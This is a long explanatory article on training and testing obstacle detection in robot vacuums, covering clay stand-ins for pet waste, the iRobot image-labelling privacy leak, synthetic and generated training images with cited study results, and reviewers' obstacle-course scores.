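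Soft waste looks different from a dried clay model because it sags, sinks into carpet and flattens when someone steps on it, while the model keeps its shape and rests on top of the carpet. If a paw or wheel drags the waste across the floor, it may become a thin streak that looks nothing like the model. Developers can imitate streaks too, but only if they anticipate them.

If the same brown paint covers every hand-made model, the software can reduce its training error by recognising the paint, and it may learn little about shape. Testing it on new models with the same paint wouldn't reveal the problem. Including photographs of real waste in the training, like those from iRobot's employees, makes this less likely because the software must also recognise unpainted waste.

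### How to measure the gap

To measure how much is lost by using stand-ins, a researcher could train one detector on stand-ins and another of the same design on real waste, then test both on real waste from homes not in either training set. The invented figures below show how their recall might compare.

| Training images | Recall on new stand-ins | Recall on real waste |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-ins | 95% | 70% |
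| Real waste | 75% | 85% |

In this example, training the detector on stand-ins instead of real waste reduces the share of real waste it finds by 15 points, from 85% to 70%. The detector trained on stand-ins scores 25 points lower on real waste than on stand-ins, but part of that drop occurs because real waste is harder to recognise.

A fair comparison requires training sets with the same number of images and a similar number of separate objects and floors. The researcher also has to set the thresholds so that both detectors raise the same number of false alarms. The most important question for a robot maker is whether stand-ins still help once it has some real photographs, and the researcher could test this by training a third detector on both kinds of image.

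The test needs a fair number of real piles. With 100 of them, the standard error of the 15-point difference is about

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 5.8 points

if the two results are independent. A gap of 15 points would stand out from chance, but a gap of 5 would not. Testing both detectors on the same piles usually gives a more precise answer. Extra photographs of the same piles help much less than new piles.

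Neither the press accounts of the j7+ nor Crall's overview of earlier image sets mentions such a comparison. Without it, nobody outside iRobot can tell how much of what the robot learned from Play-Doh carried over to real waste. The closest evidence from elsewhere is discouraging. When Gairola and colleagues trained a model on objects pasted into unlikely scenes, it improved greatly on artificial pictures but only slightly on real photographs. However, that experiment changed the objects' surroundings rather than their material, so it is a loose comparison.

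Anyone could try a rough version with public images by training a detector on MSHIT and testing it on Crall's photographs. MSHIT has 2,348 labelled boxes, about three per picture. Crall's results for detectors trained on real waste offer a starting point for comparison, but those detectors had 5,747 training images, so new ones would have to be trained on a smaller sample.

Size is another difficulty. A typical toy in MSHIT is 99 pixels across in a 960-pixel-wide picture, or about 10% of the width, while a typical pile in Crall's photographs covers only about 2%. A detector trained on the toys might miss the real piles because they are small, and the researcher could wrongly attribute the failure to the toys being plastic. Cropping Crall's photographs closer to the waste would reduce this problem, but the result would still apply mainly to parks and pavements, where Crall took most of the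 pictures.

### How the j7+ performed

*iRobot Roomba j7+ vs Roomba i1*, by RTINGS.com, shows how well the whole system works by comparing the finished robot with a cheaper iRobot model that can't recognise objects. The intervention rate in the table reflects how often the robot needed a person's help.

| | Roomba j7+ | Roomba i1 |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles avoided, bare floor | 93% | 0% |
| Obstacles avoided, carpet | 58% | 0% |
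| Intervention rate, bare floor | 0% | 27% |
| Intervention rate, carpet | 0% | 25% |
| Always avoided pet waste | Yes | No |

The j7+ was clearly better. It always avoided pet waste, so the obstacles it hit on carpet must have been other things. RTINGS.com's *iRobot Roomba j7+ Robot Vacuum Review* (2021) notes that the robot might nudge larger obstacles such as shoes. The review also calls the loss of performance on carpet slight, which seems to understate a drop of 35 points, though it adds that some other robots lose far more.

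These scores don't isolate the effect of the hand-made examples. The i1 lacks the j7+'s forward-facing camera and recognition software, so the comparison measures the whole system. The j7+ also stays so far from many obstacles that it leaves some floor around them uncleaned. That distance would help it avoid waste even if its detector located the waste slightly wrong. RTINGS.com added the obstacle test to its review in April 2025, more than three years after the launch, and iRobot may have improved the software with new images by then. To isolate the effect of the hand-made examples, someone would have to run the same robot on the same course with two versions of the software, one trained without them.

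Reviewed's *These two robot vacs claim to avoid dog poop* describes a test with its own fake dog poop. The testers mixed brownie mix, chunky peanut butter, powdered sugar and milk, shaped the mixture into piles of different sizes and asked a panel of judges to approve them. They arranged the piles as a maze on a bare conference table. The j7+ touched none of them in several runs from different starting points. Samsung's JetBot 90 AI+ nudged one pile and backed away.

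This is modest evidence that the j7+ had learned more than the look of painted Play-Doh, because peanut butter and brownie mix have a different texture. But the piles were the only things on a featureless table. A robot that avoided every object would have done just as well, and so might one that couldn't tell a pile from a dark sock. The testers decided against a more liquid imitation because it might have caused an electrical short, so their test, like iRobot's guarantee, didn't cover runnier waste.

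### The cost of pictures from real homes

A clay model can stand in for a rare hazard in training images, but the software also has to learn what ordinary homes look like. According to an IBM article, iRobot said 95% of its training images came from the homes of volunteers, some of them employees. The article also reports that iRobot had shared more than 2 million images with Scale AI, which hires people to label pictures, and an unknown number with other labelling companies.

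Workers in Venezuela who labelled images from test robots in a 2020 project shared at least 15 of them in social media groups. MIT Technology Review's *Roomba testers feel misled after intimate images ended up on Facebook* (2023) reports that these included pictures of a child and of a woman on the toilet. Its interviews suggested that other sensitive images had probably leaked too. iRobot ended its contract with Scale AI shortly after the magazine asked about the pictures.

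The reporter Eileen Guo explained in Marketplace's *How private images captured by a robot vacuum ended up online* (2023) that labellers in Venezuela shared the images to get help identifying strange shapes in homes very different from those around them, not to violate anyone's privacy. Unfamiliar objects can therefore cause problems before training begins. If a labeller guesses wrong, the software learns the mistake, and if the labeller asks colleagues, more people may see a private picture than its owner expected.

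Angle defended iRobot by saying that it needed real images to train its software and that the images came from paid data collectors and employees who had signed consent agreements. The company also stressed that the test robots carried a sticker with a video-recording notice, and that no customer's robot had taken the pictures.

Nearly a dozen people who had taken part in iRobot's data collection between 2019 and 2022 contacted MIT Technology Review, and many felt misled. The agreements they shared allowed the company to use their images for machine learning but never explicitly mentioned that other people would look at the images. iRobot replied that tests in which it collected images for labelling had additional terms. One tester, who works in IT, thought iRobot had disclosed the data collection responsibly but objected to the way it let a contractor export the images. Testers said they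 received gift cards worth $30 to $120 for weeks of regular cleaning runs.

iRobot also encouraged its data collectors to remove anything sensitive, including children, from the rooms where the robot operated. That protects privacy if people follow it, and the leaked pictures show that they didn't always. It may also make the pictures less useful, because people who tidy up for a camera probably remove some of the odd things that the software most needs to see.

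Stand-ins for pet waste avoid much of the privacy problem, because a developer can photograph Play-Doh on a laboratory floor without recording anyone's home. But if the laboratory has only a few floors and pieces of furniture, the pictures will be less varied than those from volunteers' homes. Photographing the stand-ins in real homes would add variety but bring back the privacy problem.

### Pictures from customers

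Customers' robots could supply far more variety than a few hundred volunteers. When the j7+ came out, Angle told Metz that each time the robot detected an obstacle, its owner could choose whether to add the picture to iRobot's training data. IBM later reported that iRobot had started using its app to ask customers for consent to share photos they had selected. Under its privacy policy, iRobot could collect only the audio, video and pictures that customers explicitly shared. In its statement to Marketplace in January 2023, iRobot said that the j-series robots it sold immediately deleted any image in which they detected a person. That safeguard depends on the software recognising the person, who may be partly hidden or visible only from the knees down.

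According to IBM, some other makers didn't use customers' photographs at all, while others had built-in features for sending them to the company. These accounts date from 2021 to early 2023, so they aren't a reliable guide to what makers do now.

Even with full consent, the pictures that customers shared through the j7+ would make incomplete training data, because the robot offered to share a picture when it had detected an obstacle. If it met 1,000 piles of waste and detected 900, owners could share pictures of those 900, but the robot would offer none of the 100 it missed. Training on the shared pictures would mostly reinforce what the software already recognised. Owners whose robots missed a pile had a good reason to contact iRobot, since the guarantee entitled them to a new robot. A photograph from such a claim would be more useful for training than another picture of a pile that the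 robot had avoided.

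## Can rendered and generated images replace missing photographs?

Volunteers and customers can't supply many photographs of a hazard that robots rarely encounter or fail to detect. A manufacturer can add synthetic images, made by pasting objects into photographs, rendering scenes or using a generative model. Software can produce thousands of these images in an hour and can often record where it placed each object, so nobody has to draw boxes around the objects by hand. But a detector trained on the images can also learn their flaws.

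### Pasting cut-outs into photographs

*Cut, Paste and Learn* (Dwibedi, Misra and Hebert, 2017) describes a quick way to teach a detector to recognize the products in a particular kitchen. The method started with 600 photographs of each product from many angles, and a network separated the product from its background. Software then pasted the cut-outs into photographs of indoor scenes at random positions, sizes and angles, with some overlapping or running off the edge of the picture. Because the software set each position, it could calculate the box around each product without a person drawing it.

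The pictures look odd, since a cereal box may hang in mid-air or be lit from a different side than the room. The researchers argued that this matters little, because a detector mostly uses the area in and around an object. The edges of the cut-outs matter more, since a detector can learn to find pasted edges instead of products. The researchers therefore made three copies of each scene that differed only in how the software blended the edges. On real kitchen photographs, this raised average precision from 65.9 to 73.7 (out of 100, averaged over the products). Adding other products for the detector to ignore raised it to 76.2. Without objects that partly hide one another, the score fell from 73.7 to 63.1.

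The next table compares detectors trained on real images, on about 6,000 pasted images, and on both. The first column gives scores on new kitchens from the same collection as the real training images, and the second gives scores on a different collection.

| Training images | Same collection | Different collection |
|---|---|---|
| All real images | 86.3 | 41.9 |
| Pasted images | 76.2 | 36.5 |
| All real and pasted images | 88.8 | 51.1 |
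| 10% of the real images | not reported | 15.8 |
| 10% of the real images and pasted images | not reported | 43.2 |

In the different collection, a detector trained on pasted images and a tenth of the real images did slightly better than one trained on all the real images alone. The real training images showed some products from only a few sides, and the detector trained only on those images missed the products when they were seen from other sides.

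These results are for specific products. The detector only had to find the same design of cereal box again, whereas pet waste varies in appearance. The method was still in use for specific objects in 2023, when *A High-Resolution Dataset for Instance Detection with Multi-View Instance Capture* used it as a strong baseline with five popular detectors.

### Random colours, light and viewpoints

A renderer can draw a 3D model of an object from any side, while a pasted photograph shows only the side that was photographed. Rendered images differ from real photographs in many small ways. Domain randomisation addresses this by varying the rendered images so widely that a vision model trained on them can treat real photographs as one more variation.

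Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, put 3D models of cones, cubes and other simple shapes on a simulated table. For each picture, the software changed the lights, the camera position and the number of other objects, and gave every surface a new plain colour, gradient or chequerboard pattern. The simulator supplied the object's position as the label. Networks trained on these pictures located the shapes in 480 real webcam pictures to within about 1.5 centimetres on average. The error on simulated pictures was 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres, so some of what the networks had learned applied only to the simulator.

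Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018) tried the method on cars in *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*. They rendered 36 car models with about 8,000 random textures, added random shapes and trees for the detector to ignore, and placed everything over random photographs. They trained three detectors on these 100,000 almost cartoonish pictures and, for comparison, on 2,500 careful renderings of the same streets as in the test collection. Two of the detectors did better with the cartoonish pictures. The third and strongest scored 78.1 with them and 79.7 with the careful renderings.

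After further training on 6,000 real photographs, that detector scored 98.5, about 2 points higher than with real photographs alone. In the comparison of the two kinds of rendering, the researchers stopped training when the test score levelled off and reported the best results, so those scores are somewhat inflated.

They also switched off one kind of variation at a time. Using a single fixed light lowered the score from 73.7 to 67.6, and leaving out the random textures lowered it to 69.0. Random textures force a detector to rely on shape, which works for cars and probably for shoes. This may work less well for pet waste, because its shape varies a lot and its colour and surface help identify it. A maker could vary the colour within a realistic range instead of using random textures.

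### Realistic rendered rooms

Other renderers aim for realism. They furnish a room, drop objects into it and simulate how the objects come to rest, so that none hang in mid-air. *A Fog Robotics Approach to Deep Robot Learning* (2019) describes this method for a robot that tidies floors. Its simulator dropped between 5 and 25 household and workshop objects at a time and produced 20,000 labelled pictures. The researchers also took 212 pictures of real objects on a white tiled floor and labelled them by hand, drawing about 3,300 boxes at an average of 15.4 objects per picture.

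In *Stillleben*, Schwarz and Behnke (2020) also simulated camera noise. They got results comparable to those of a model trained in the usual way, without using any training pictures from YCB-Video, a standard collection of household objects in clutter. *Synthetica* (2024) describes a much larger effort, with 2.7 million pictures. Some show rooms that software generated from rules, and others show objects in front of panoramic photographs. The researchers added many objects from other libraries to teach the detector what to ignore.

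A rendered room contains only the objects that someone has modelled. *Utilisation of Vision Systems and Digital Twin for Maintaining Cleanliness* (2024) describes a litter detector that researchers developed in a simulated railway station and then tried in a university corridor. They had to retrain it on another set of images first, and it still mistook some display cases and posters, which the simulated station lacked, for litter. Homes contain more unusual objects than stations do, and soft objects such as socks are harder to simulate than rigid ones.

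### Painting an object into a photograph

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. Given a text prompt, it can turn pure noise into a new picture in many small steps. In inpainting, a developer marks part of a real photograph, and the model fills in that part while keeping the rest. The developer could mark a patch of carpet, type "dog waste" and get a picture of waste on that carpet with plausible light and shadows.

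The marked area can serve as the label, but the new object may not fill it. Suppose the area is 100 pixels square and the model paints a pile 60 pixels square inside it. The two squares overlap by

60² / 100² = 36%

of their combined area. Tests commonly require 50%, so training would teach the detector to draw a box that a test would count as wrong. *Bootstrapping Corner Cases* (2025) reports this problem with aircraft painted into photographs of the sky. The diffusion model's aircraft looked good but gave inaccurate boxes, while an older kind of model filled the marked area exactly but got the colours wrong.

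*Free-Lunch Augmentation by Revisiting Diffusion-Based Data Generation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Object Detection* (2026) presents a method that starts from photographs with labelled boxes around objects. A language model describes each photograph, and a diffusion model repaints the object inside its box and the background around it. The method reuses the existing box, although the repainted object may fit it badly.

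The model may also generate the wrong thing, so *VERIA* (2026), which adds rare objects to driving scenes, checks the results. A vision-language model suggests varieties of the rare object, the diffusion model generates them, and software examines both the whole scene and a close-up, then discards failures.

Agarwal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Object-Centric Data Synthesis for Category-level Object Detection*, arranged cut-outs of real objects on a blank background and had a diffusion model paint a scene that followed their outlines. The model often painted nonsensical objects, so they pasted the real cut-outs back on top. This makes the object and its bounding box as accurate as in ordinary cut-and-paste, but apart from a basic colour correction, the cut-out keeps the lighting of its original photograph.

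### Real, synthetic or both?

Agarwal and colleagues also ran one of the more useful comparisons for household robots. They trained detectors to find toy cars, cans, snack boxes and ramen boxes. The training images showed 22 objects, and the test images showed 20 different ones in different videos. The training images were real video frames, ordinary cut-and-paste pictures, their diffusion pictures or one of two kinds of 3D rendering. In the first kind, objects float at random in front of a panoramic photograph. In the second, they rest on surfaces in a photographed room. The table gives average precision on real frames.

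| Training images | Real | Cut-and-paste | Diffusion | 3D, floating | 3D, on surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.7 | 35 | 41 | 38 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 17 | 34 | 42 | 40 | 40 |
| 5,000 | 41 | 38 | 44 | 42 | 33 |
| 10,000 | 47 | 39 | 41 | 43 | 37 |
| 20,000 | not tested | 33 | 37 | 43 | 30 |

Every synthetic method was far better than real frames with 200 images, but real frames were best with 10,000. The real frames came from only 75 videos, so a small sample of them probably contained little variety.

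The synthetic scores hardly improved between 200 and 20,000 images, and some fell. All the images showed the same 22 objects, so the lack of variety in objects probably limited the detectors.

Putting objects on surfaces usually gave worse results than letting them float. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the more realistic placement reduced the range of viewpoints. This may not apply to a robot vacuum, whose camera always looks along the floor at things lying on it.

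The order of training matters too. In a separate experiment, a detector trained on images of floating 3D objects and then on 2.5% of the real frames (about 290) scored 62.8, compared with 51.7 when the two kinds of image were mixed from the start. Training on synthetic images first scored higher in 10 of 12 such comparisons, and both exceptions involved the objects on surfaces.

Studies of industrial objects also support combining real and synthetic images. *The Impact of Synthetic Data on Object Detection Model Performance* (2025) found that synthetic images of pallets were not enough on their own, even when up to 500 of them were compared with 160 real ones. Adding synthetic images to a tenth of the real ones gave the most notable gain.

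In *A Synthetic Dataset for Manometry Recognition in Robotic Applications* (2025), a pressure gauge detector trained on 2,500 real images scored 93.6. Adding 2,500 synthetic images raised the score to 96.2, but adding 7,500 lowered it to 92.8 according to the results table, although the text calls this an improvement. Replacing half of the real images with synthetic ones gave 86.8. The study didn't test the remaining 1,250 real images alone, so the synthetic ones may still have helped.

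*Synthetic Object Compositions for Scalable and Accurate Learning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the most impressive results for rare classes. The team used an image generator to make pictures of single objects on a white background, then cut the objects out and combined 5 to 20 of them in each new picture. Another model added a background and matched the lighting. This sometimes changed the colours of small objects, so the team blended the original cut-outs back in.

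The pictures were tested on LVIS, a collection with many rarely photographed classes. A detector already trained on 1.4 million real examples was trained further on one of three sets of images.

| Further training | Average precision, rare classes |
|---|---|
| None | 10.1 |
| 20 million web images, labelled by software | 17.3 |
| 200,000 images, labelled by people | 21.5 |
| 50,000 synthetic images | 23.5 |

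This comparison somewhat favours the synthetic images, because Huang and colleagues generated them for categories from LVIS and two other collections, while the web images were more general. "Rare" here means rare in LVIS, so the generator may have been trained on thousands of web pictures of the same objects.

*Gen-n-Val* (2025) compares equal numbers of real and synthetic examples for the rare classes of LVIS. A detector scored 1.78 with 4,000 real examples, 1.82 with 4,000 synthetic ones and 6.28 with both, which was also higher than its score with 8,000 real examples. All these scores are very low, but the synthetic examples seem to have added something that more real ones from the same collection didn't.

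### What can a generator add?

The main objection to generated images is that a generator is limited by its own training photographs. If few of them show pet waste, it may draw pet waste badly, and if many do, the robot's maker could train on those photographs directly.

*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (Geng, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) tested the second part of this argument. The team generated pictures for five recognition tasks with Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of 2 billion captioned images. They also searched LAION-2B for real pictures of the same things, and trained CLIP models on each set separately. On every task, the models trained on real pictures did as well as or better than those trained on generated ones.

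The difference was largest for types of aircraft. Accuracy was 64.9% before the extra training, 68.7% after training on 139,000 generated pictures and 82.7% after training on as many real ones. It took 500,000 generated pictures to match 15,000 real ones. Adding generated pictures to the full set of real ones lowered accuracy.

The model trained on generated pictures was less accurate than the one trained on real pictures, partly because the generated ones had wrong details, such as airliners with too many engines. To test the effect of small image flaws separately, Geng and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to add such flaws to the real pictures. Accuracy fell, but it stayed above that of the model trained on generated pictures, so both the flaws and the wrong details contributed.

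In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) tested 13 image generators from 2022 to 2025 and found that newer ones tended to produce worse training images when the prompt was only the name of the object. In a smaller test, detectors trained on real photographs had an average precision of 47.6, compared with 32.1 for those trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) and 8.2 for those trained on images from Qwen-Image (August 2025).

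The newer models produced attractive images, but the images resembled one another and their fine textures were unlike those in real photographs. Detailed prompts made the images more varied but hardly improved the textures. This is a concern for recognizing pet waste, because a robot may need texture to tell it from a dark sock.

Huang and colleagues nevertheless got good results with Flux-dev, one of the generators that did badly in this test. They used up to 200 different descriptions per category, arranged the objects themselves and started from a detector already trained on many real images. So generated images can still be useful alongside photographs even if they are poor replacements for them.

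Information theory gives the objection a more exact form. Let T be what a detector needs to know, D the generator's training photographs and S the generated pictures. If S depends on T only through D, then

I(T; S) ≤ I(T; D),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Generated pictures can't reveal more about pet waste than the photographs behind them. But the condition fails as soon as the maker contributes something of its own, and the best replies to the objection rely on this.

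Rendered and generated images can add new combinations of object and scene. Geng and colleagues suggest generating combinations that are absent from the generator's training photographs. Huang and colleagues found some support for this. Their model scored 10.0 when they chose each object's distance from the camera and position in the scene without regard to its kind, compared with 8.6 when they copied the typical layouts of COCO. But the pasted objects that Gairola and colleagues used helped little on real photographs.

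Images rendered from a 3D scan show the actual object. *SynGallery* (2026) placed catalogue photographs of paintings on the walls of virtual galleries and rendered each painting from several positions, as a visitor would see it. A recognition model scored 73.5 after training on 12,403 renderings and 67.2 after training on the same number of catalogue photographs. Paintings are about the easiest objects for this method because they are flat and never change shape. A sock is harder because it can lie in countless ways and a scan captures only one of them.

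A few real photographs can also guide the generator. *SynSpill* (2025) used 150 photographs of real factories to give generated scenes realistic textures, colours and layouts before adding spills. A robot maker could do this with pictures of living-room floors. However, an earlier comparison that Geng and colleagues cite found that, when real data were scarce, pictures retrieved from LAION still worked better than those from a generator adapted to the task.

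Photographs retrieved from the web can show an object from the wrong viewpoint for a household robot. People photograph dog waste from standing height, for example, but a robot vacuum's camera is only a few centimetres above the floor. A maker should still search for real pictures first, because searching takes little effort.

### An example with 50 photographs

Suppose a maker has 50 real photographs of pet waste, two of each of 25 piles, and 10,000 pictures of empty floors from 200 homes. Before making any synthetic images, it should set aside 10 piles and 40 homes for testing. That leaves 30 photographs of 15 piles and about 8,000 floor pictures for training.

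| Method | What it could add | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-and-paste | 240,000 pairings of a photograph with a floor | Piles other than the 15, and sides that nobody photographed |
| Domain randomisation | Any viewpoint and light, if the maker scans some piles or clay models | Real surfaces, and shapes that nobody scanned |
| Rendered homes | Correct shadows, reflections and piles half hidden by furniture | The real clutter that nobody modelled |
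| Inpainting | New shapes and surfaces on the maker's own floors | Any look of pet waste that the generator never learned |

For cut-and-paste, the maker can calculate how large a pile should appear. Let the camera be level at a height h, with a focal length of f pixels. A pile of width S at distance d is w = f × S/d pixels wide and touches the floor y = f × h/d pixels below the horizon. Dividing one by the other gives

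w / y = S / h.

With a camera 8 centimetres above the floor, a pile 5 centimetres wide should appear 5/8 as wide in the image as the distance from the horizon down to where the pile touches the floor. In the earlier example, such a pile was 32 pixels wide at half a metre and 8 at two metres, so it should touch the floor 51 and 13 pixels below the horizon. Random pasting often breaks this rule. The maker could create some pictures that follow the rule and some that break it, then check on real photographs which kind helps more.

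Inpainted pictures need to be checked to make sure they show the intended object. Suppose the generator makes 10,000 pictures and 30% show something other than pet waste. If the checking software removes 90% of the bad pictures and 10% of the good ones, 6,300 good and 300 bad pictures remain, so 4.5% are still wrong. The software may be much less accurate for a rare hazard, because it probably learned from web images similar to those the generator learned from. The general-purpose detector that Crall tested found only a quarter of the dog waste in the validation photographs. Having a person check the pictures may work better, since one person can look through a few thousand in a day.

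The maker should also paste or paint harmless things, such as socks and leaves, into other floor pictures. If every edited picture contained pet waste, the detector could learn to find signs of editing.

If a robot maker mixed 30 real images with 10,000 synthetic ones, the real ones would make up only 0.3% of the total. *Understanding Trade offs When Conditioning Synthetic Data* (2025) gives real and synthetic images half the total weight each, and its experiments use as few as 32 real images, with ten synthetic images per real one. With that weighting, each of the maker's real images would count as much as 333 synthetic ones. The maker could also train on the synthetic images first and finish with the real ones, which worked better in most of Agarwal and colleagues' comparisons.

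The maker then has to test the detector on real photographs of the 10 piles it set aside. More synthetic images would share the flaws of the training images, so a detector that relied on those flaws would still score well. Generated pictures may also be too easy. Adamkiewicz and colleagues found that classifiers trained on real photographs usually recognised generated pictures well, but classifiers trained on generated pictures did poorly on real photographs. Generated scenes can help a maker look for failures, but they can't show how often the detector finds real waste.

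Real photographs of the 15 training piles would also be misleading, because the detector could recognise those particular piles, as Dwibedi and colleagues' detectors recognised particular products in kitchens. The maker should count false alarms on the 2,000 floor pictures from the reserved homes, since the detector may have learned the other floors.

Ten piles are a very small test set. If the detector finds eight, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. The next real photographs the maker obtains may therefore be more useful for testing than for training.

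## What do obstacle courses show about robot vacuums?

Obstacle courses test whether a finished robot stays off hazards, which matters more to owners than how often its detector finds them in photographs. Staying off them also depends on the robot's other sensors, its steering and its settings. Reviewers let robots clean rooms strewn with cables, socks and imitation pet waste. These robots are already on sale, so the results can guide buyers but come too late to keep a faulty robot from reaching the shops.

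### Nine obstacles in fixed places

RTINGS.com publishes its course in detail. According to Lanctot, the robot starts from its dock in a room with carpet over half the floor. On the bare half, the tester puts a pair of shoes, a flat sock, a coiled extension cord, a steel pet bowl and a small pile of fake pet waste. The tester puts another pair of shoes, another sock, a USB cable with its charger and a second pile of fake waste on the carpet. Every object goes in the same place in every test, so results for different robots are comparable.

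The tester films three runs and records whether the robot avoided each object and whether it needed an intervention. Interventions include freeing a robot that can't free itself and pulling a sock out of its brush. Any contact with the waste also counts as an intervention. After an intervention, the tester removes the object so the robot can't hit it again in that run.

The avoidance rate and the intervention rate each make up 28% of the score on bare floor and 20% on carpet. The remaining 4% is a bonus for always avoiding pet waste. These weights are lenient about waste. Suppose a robot avoids everything except the two piles, which it hits in every run. It avoids four of the five objects on bare floor and three of the four on carpet. If each rate converts directly into points, its score is

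28 × 0.80 + 28 × 0.80 + 20 × 0.75 + 20 × 0.75 = 74.8

out of 100. A robot that avoids the waste but nudges both pairs of shoes without getting stuck would score 89.4. With the invented costs used earlier, 200 for running over waste and 4 for nudging a shoe, the first robot does 50 times as much harm per run. A dog owner should therefore check the result for pet waste before looking at the total.

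Lanctot writes that the score comes from the worst of three runs, but the published percentages seem to combine all three. The Roomba j7+ avoided 93% of objects on bare floor and 58% on carpet. A single run with five objects on bare floor can only give a multiple of 20%, whereas three runs, with four objects on carpet, would give these percentages if the robot avoided 14 of 15 and 7 of 12. Counting only the worst run would give a noticeably lower score. A robot with a 90% chance of avoiding each of the nine objects would avoid an average of 8.1 per run, but only about 7.3 in the worst of three runs.

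### The 24-point course

Some recent robots hit almost nothing on the obstacle course used for Vacuum Wars' *The Best Robot Vacuum Obstacle Avoidance in 2026*. The course includes cords, shoes, fabric, toys, simulated pet waste and other low objects. In the September 2026 update, the Eufy Omni S2 avoided all 24 obstacles. The MOVA V70 Ultra Complete, the Narwal Freo 20 and two Ecovacs models, the T90 Pro Omni and the X12 OmniCyclone, each avoided 23.

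Vacuum Wars runs four tests with three kinds of object each, followed by a "torture test" with all the objects in the room at once. Crowding makes the task harder because the robot must track several obstacles and steer around one without hitting the next. The robot gets a point for each object it avoids.

There may be fewer than 24 different objects. Vacuum Wars' *The Best Robot Vacuums of 2026* gives 24 as the maximum combined score for the individual rounds and the torture test. Four tests with three kinds of object each make 12 kinds, so a robot might score 24 points by avoiding 12 objects twice each. Either way, 24 passes are too few to establish a low failure rate, and one unlucky pass could change the order of the top five.

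Vacuum Wars tests each robot at its maximum sensitivity. An owner who chooses a lower setting, perhaps because the robot leaves too much floor uncleaned at the highest one, will probably get worse avoidance than the score suggests. Vacuum Wars finds charging cables, drawstrings, socks, light fabric and very small toys the hardest to avoid, and says cameras have more trouble distinguishing objects that blend into the floor. It advises owners of even the best robots to remove dangerous objects and clean up pet accidents before a run.

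### Pet waste in the open and in a corner

Robots did much worse in a test by the technology site CNET. Techwalla's *How Robot Vacuums Are Tested* describes six obstacles: a lamp cord, a pet toy, a sock and simulated pet waste in three placements. CNET names the placements by the range of angles from which a robot can approach the waste: 360° in the middle of the room, 90° in a corner and 180° presumably against a wall. Each robot encounters each obstacle in three runs.

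Of the first 24 robots, seven avoided none of the six obstacles, and the best avoided five. One of the seven, the 3i S10 Ultra, ran over the cord of its own dock, although its maker advertises it as achieving "perfect obstacle avoidance".

CNET's own guide, by Kumar, in *Best Robot Vacuums*, adds details for individual models. The table combines the two accounts.

| Robot | Avoided | Reported failures |
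|---|---|---|
| SwitchBot S20 | 5 of 6 | Waste at 180°, which wrapped around a wheel |
| Yeedi M14 Plus | 5 of 6 | Waste in the corner |
| Eufy E28 | 5 of 6 | Not specified |
| Dreame D10S Ultra | 4 of 6 | Not specified |
| Dreame X50 Ultra | 3 of 6 | Not specified |
| Mova Z60 | 3 of 6 | Not specified |
| Yeedi S16 Plus | 2 of 6 | Waste in two placements, toy and sock |
| Roomba 205 | 1 of 6 | Everything except the waste in the corner |
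| 3i S10 Ultra | 0 of 6 | Everything |

Techwalla gives the Mova Z60's cleaning results to a model called the V50, so one of the two accounts probably has the name wrong.

Kumar credits the Mova with avoiding pet waste, a sock and a pet toy. Since it avoided only three obstacles, it must have hit the cord, as well as the waste in its other two placements. The guide also recommends the Yeedi S16 Plus for detecting and avoiding pet waste, although the robot hit the waste in two placements and got some stuck in its roller. So a robot that "avoids pet waste" may have done so in only one of three placements.

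None of the robots in this table is among Vacuum Wars' top five, so the gap between the two sets of scores could come from the robots, the courses or the settings. Selection also affects the gap, because the Vacuum Wars ranking lists only the best performers, while the CNET results include the worst. Testing the same models on both courses would show how much of the gap comes from the courses.

The CNET results also suggest that robots that clean well tend to be worse at avoiding obstacles. The Mova picked up 65% of the test sand on average and avoided three obstacles, while the Yeedi M14 Plus picked up 50% and avoided five. The Dreame D10S Ultra is a partial exception, as it picked up 62% and avoided four. Adrian Dunkley, an AI researcher CNET interviewed, said that fast movement and strong suction leave less time to check for objects, and that relaxing the avoidance threshold improves cleaning.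 His explanation is plausible, but CNET compared different models instead of changing the speed or threshold of one. The app for another robot, the Noesis Florio, displays a warning that its pet mode may reduce obstacle avoidance. Some collisions may therefore happen because the maker chose to have the robot clean more floor, even when the camera has detected the object.

### What a count of 300 objects leaves out

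Makers often advertise how many types of object a robot can recognise. Roborock claims 108 for the Saros Z70, and Vacuum Wars lists "300+" for both the MOVA V70 and the Narwal Freo 20. Those two robots each lost one point on Vacuum Wars' obstacle course, while the Eufy that avoided everything has no count in its listing. A one-point difference is too small to show whether recognising more types of object helps.

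Each course tests only a small part of such a list. If Vacuum Wars uses 12 kinds of object, it covers at most 4% of a list of 300. RTINGS.com uses six kinds and CNET four. They chose common hazards, which is sensible for buyers, but a robot could pass all three courses and fail on most of the other objects its maker says it can recognise.

Sources can disagree on how many types of object a robot recognizes. Roborock claims over 300 for the Saros 20, while BGR's *Roborock Saros 20 Robot Vacuum Review* gives up to 201. The reviewer reports that the robot at first tried to suck up cables in his home, although cables are among the most common hazards that makers train for. It later began avoiding those areas. It may have remembered where the cables were, which wouldn't help with a cable in a new place.

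A robot may also recognise an object without being able to handle it. Kumar found that the Saros Z70 could recognise the objects it had been trained on, but its arm usually couldn't pick up things like pet toys.

### What makers test before release

Makers presumably run their own obstacle courses before they sell a robot. The best public evidence of their testing is about iRobot, which ran test robots in the homes of paid volunteers and employees and held back some of the j7+'s labels at launch. The press accounts omit the standard a label had to meet and the number of hazards the test robots encountered and missed.

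Such figures would let readers check a claim like 3i's. A useful report would give the number of homes and, for each kind of object, the number of encounters, misses and false alarms. It would also name the software version, since an update can change a robot's behaviour. Vacuum Wars expects its ranking to change when existing models receive meaningful updates.

Testing with volunteers or sending an update to a few customers first could reveal failures that no laboratory course would. But as with the pictures customers share, the robot can't report a failure it doesn't detect, so it may drive over pet waste and log the cleaning as a success.

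### Judging imitations by imitations

Testers use fake waste instead of real waste. TechGearLab's comes in two sizes, and Expert Reviews' *How we test robot vacuum cleaners* describes putting down a convincing-looking fake with a sock and a phone cable. But a fake that convinces a person may look quite different from real waste to a neural network, and the reverse is also possible.

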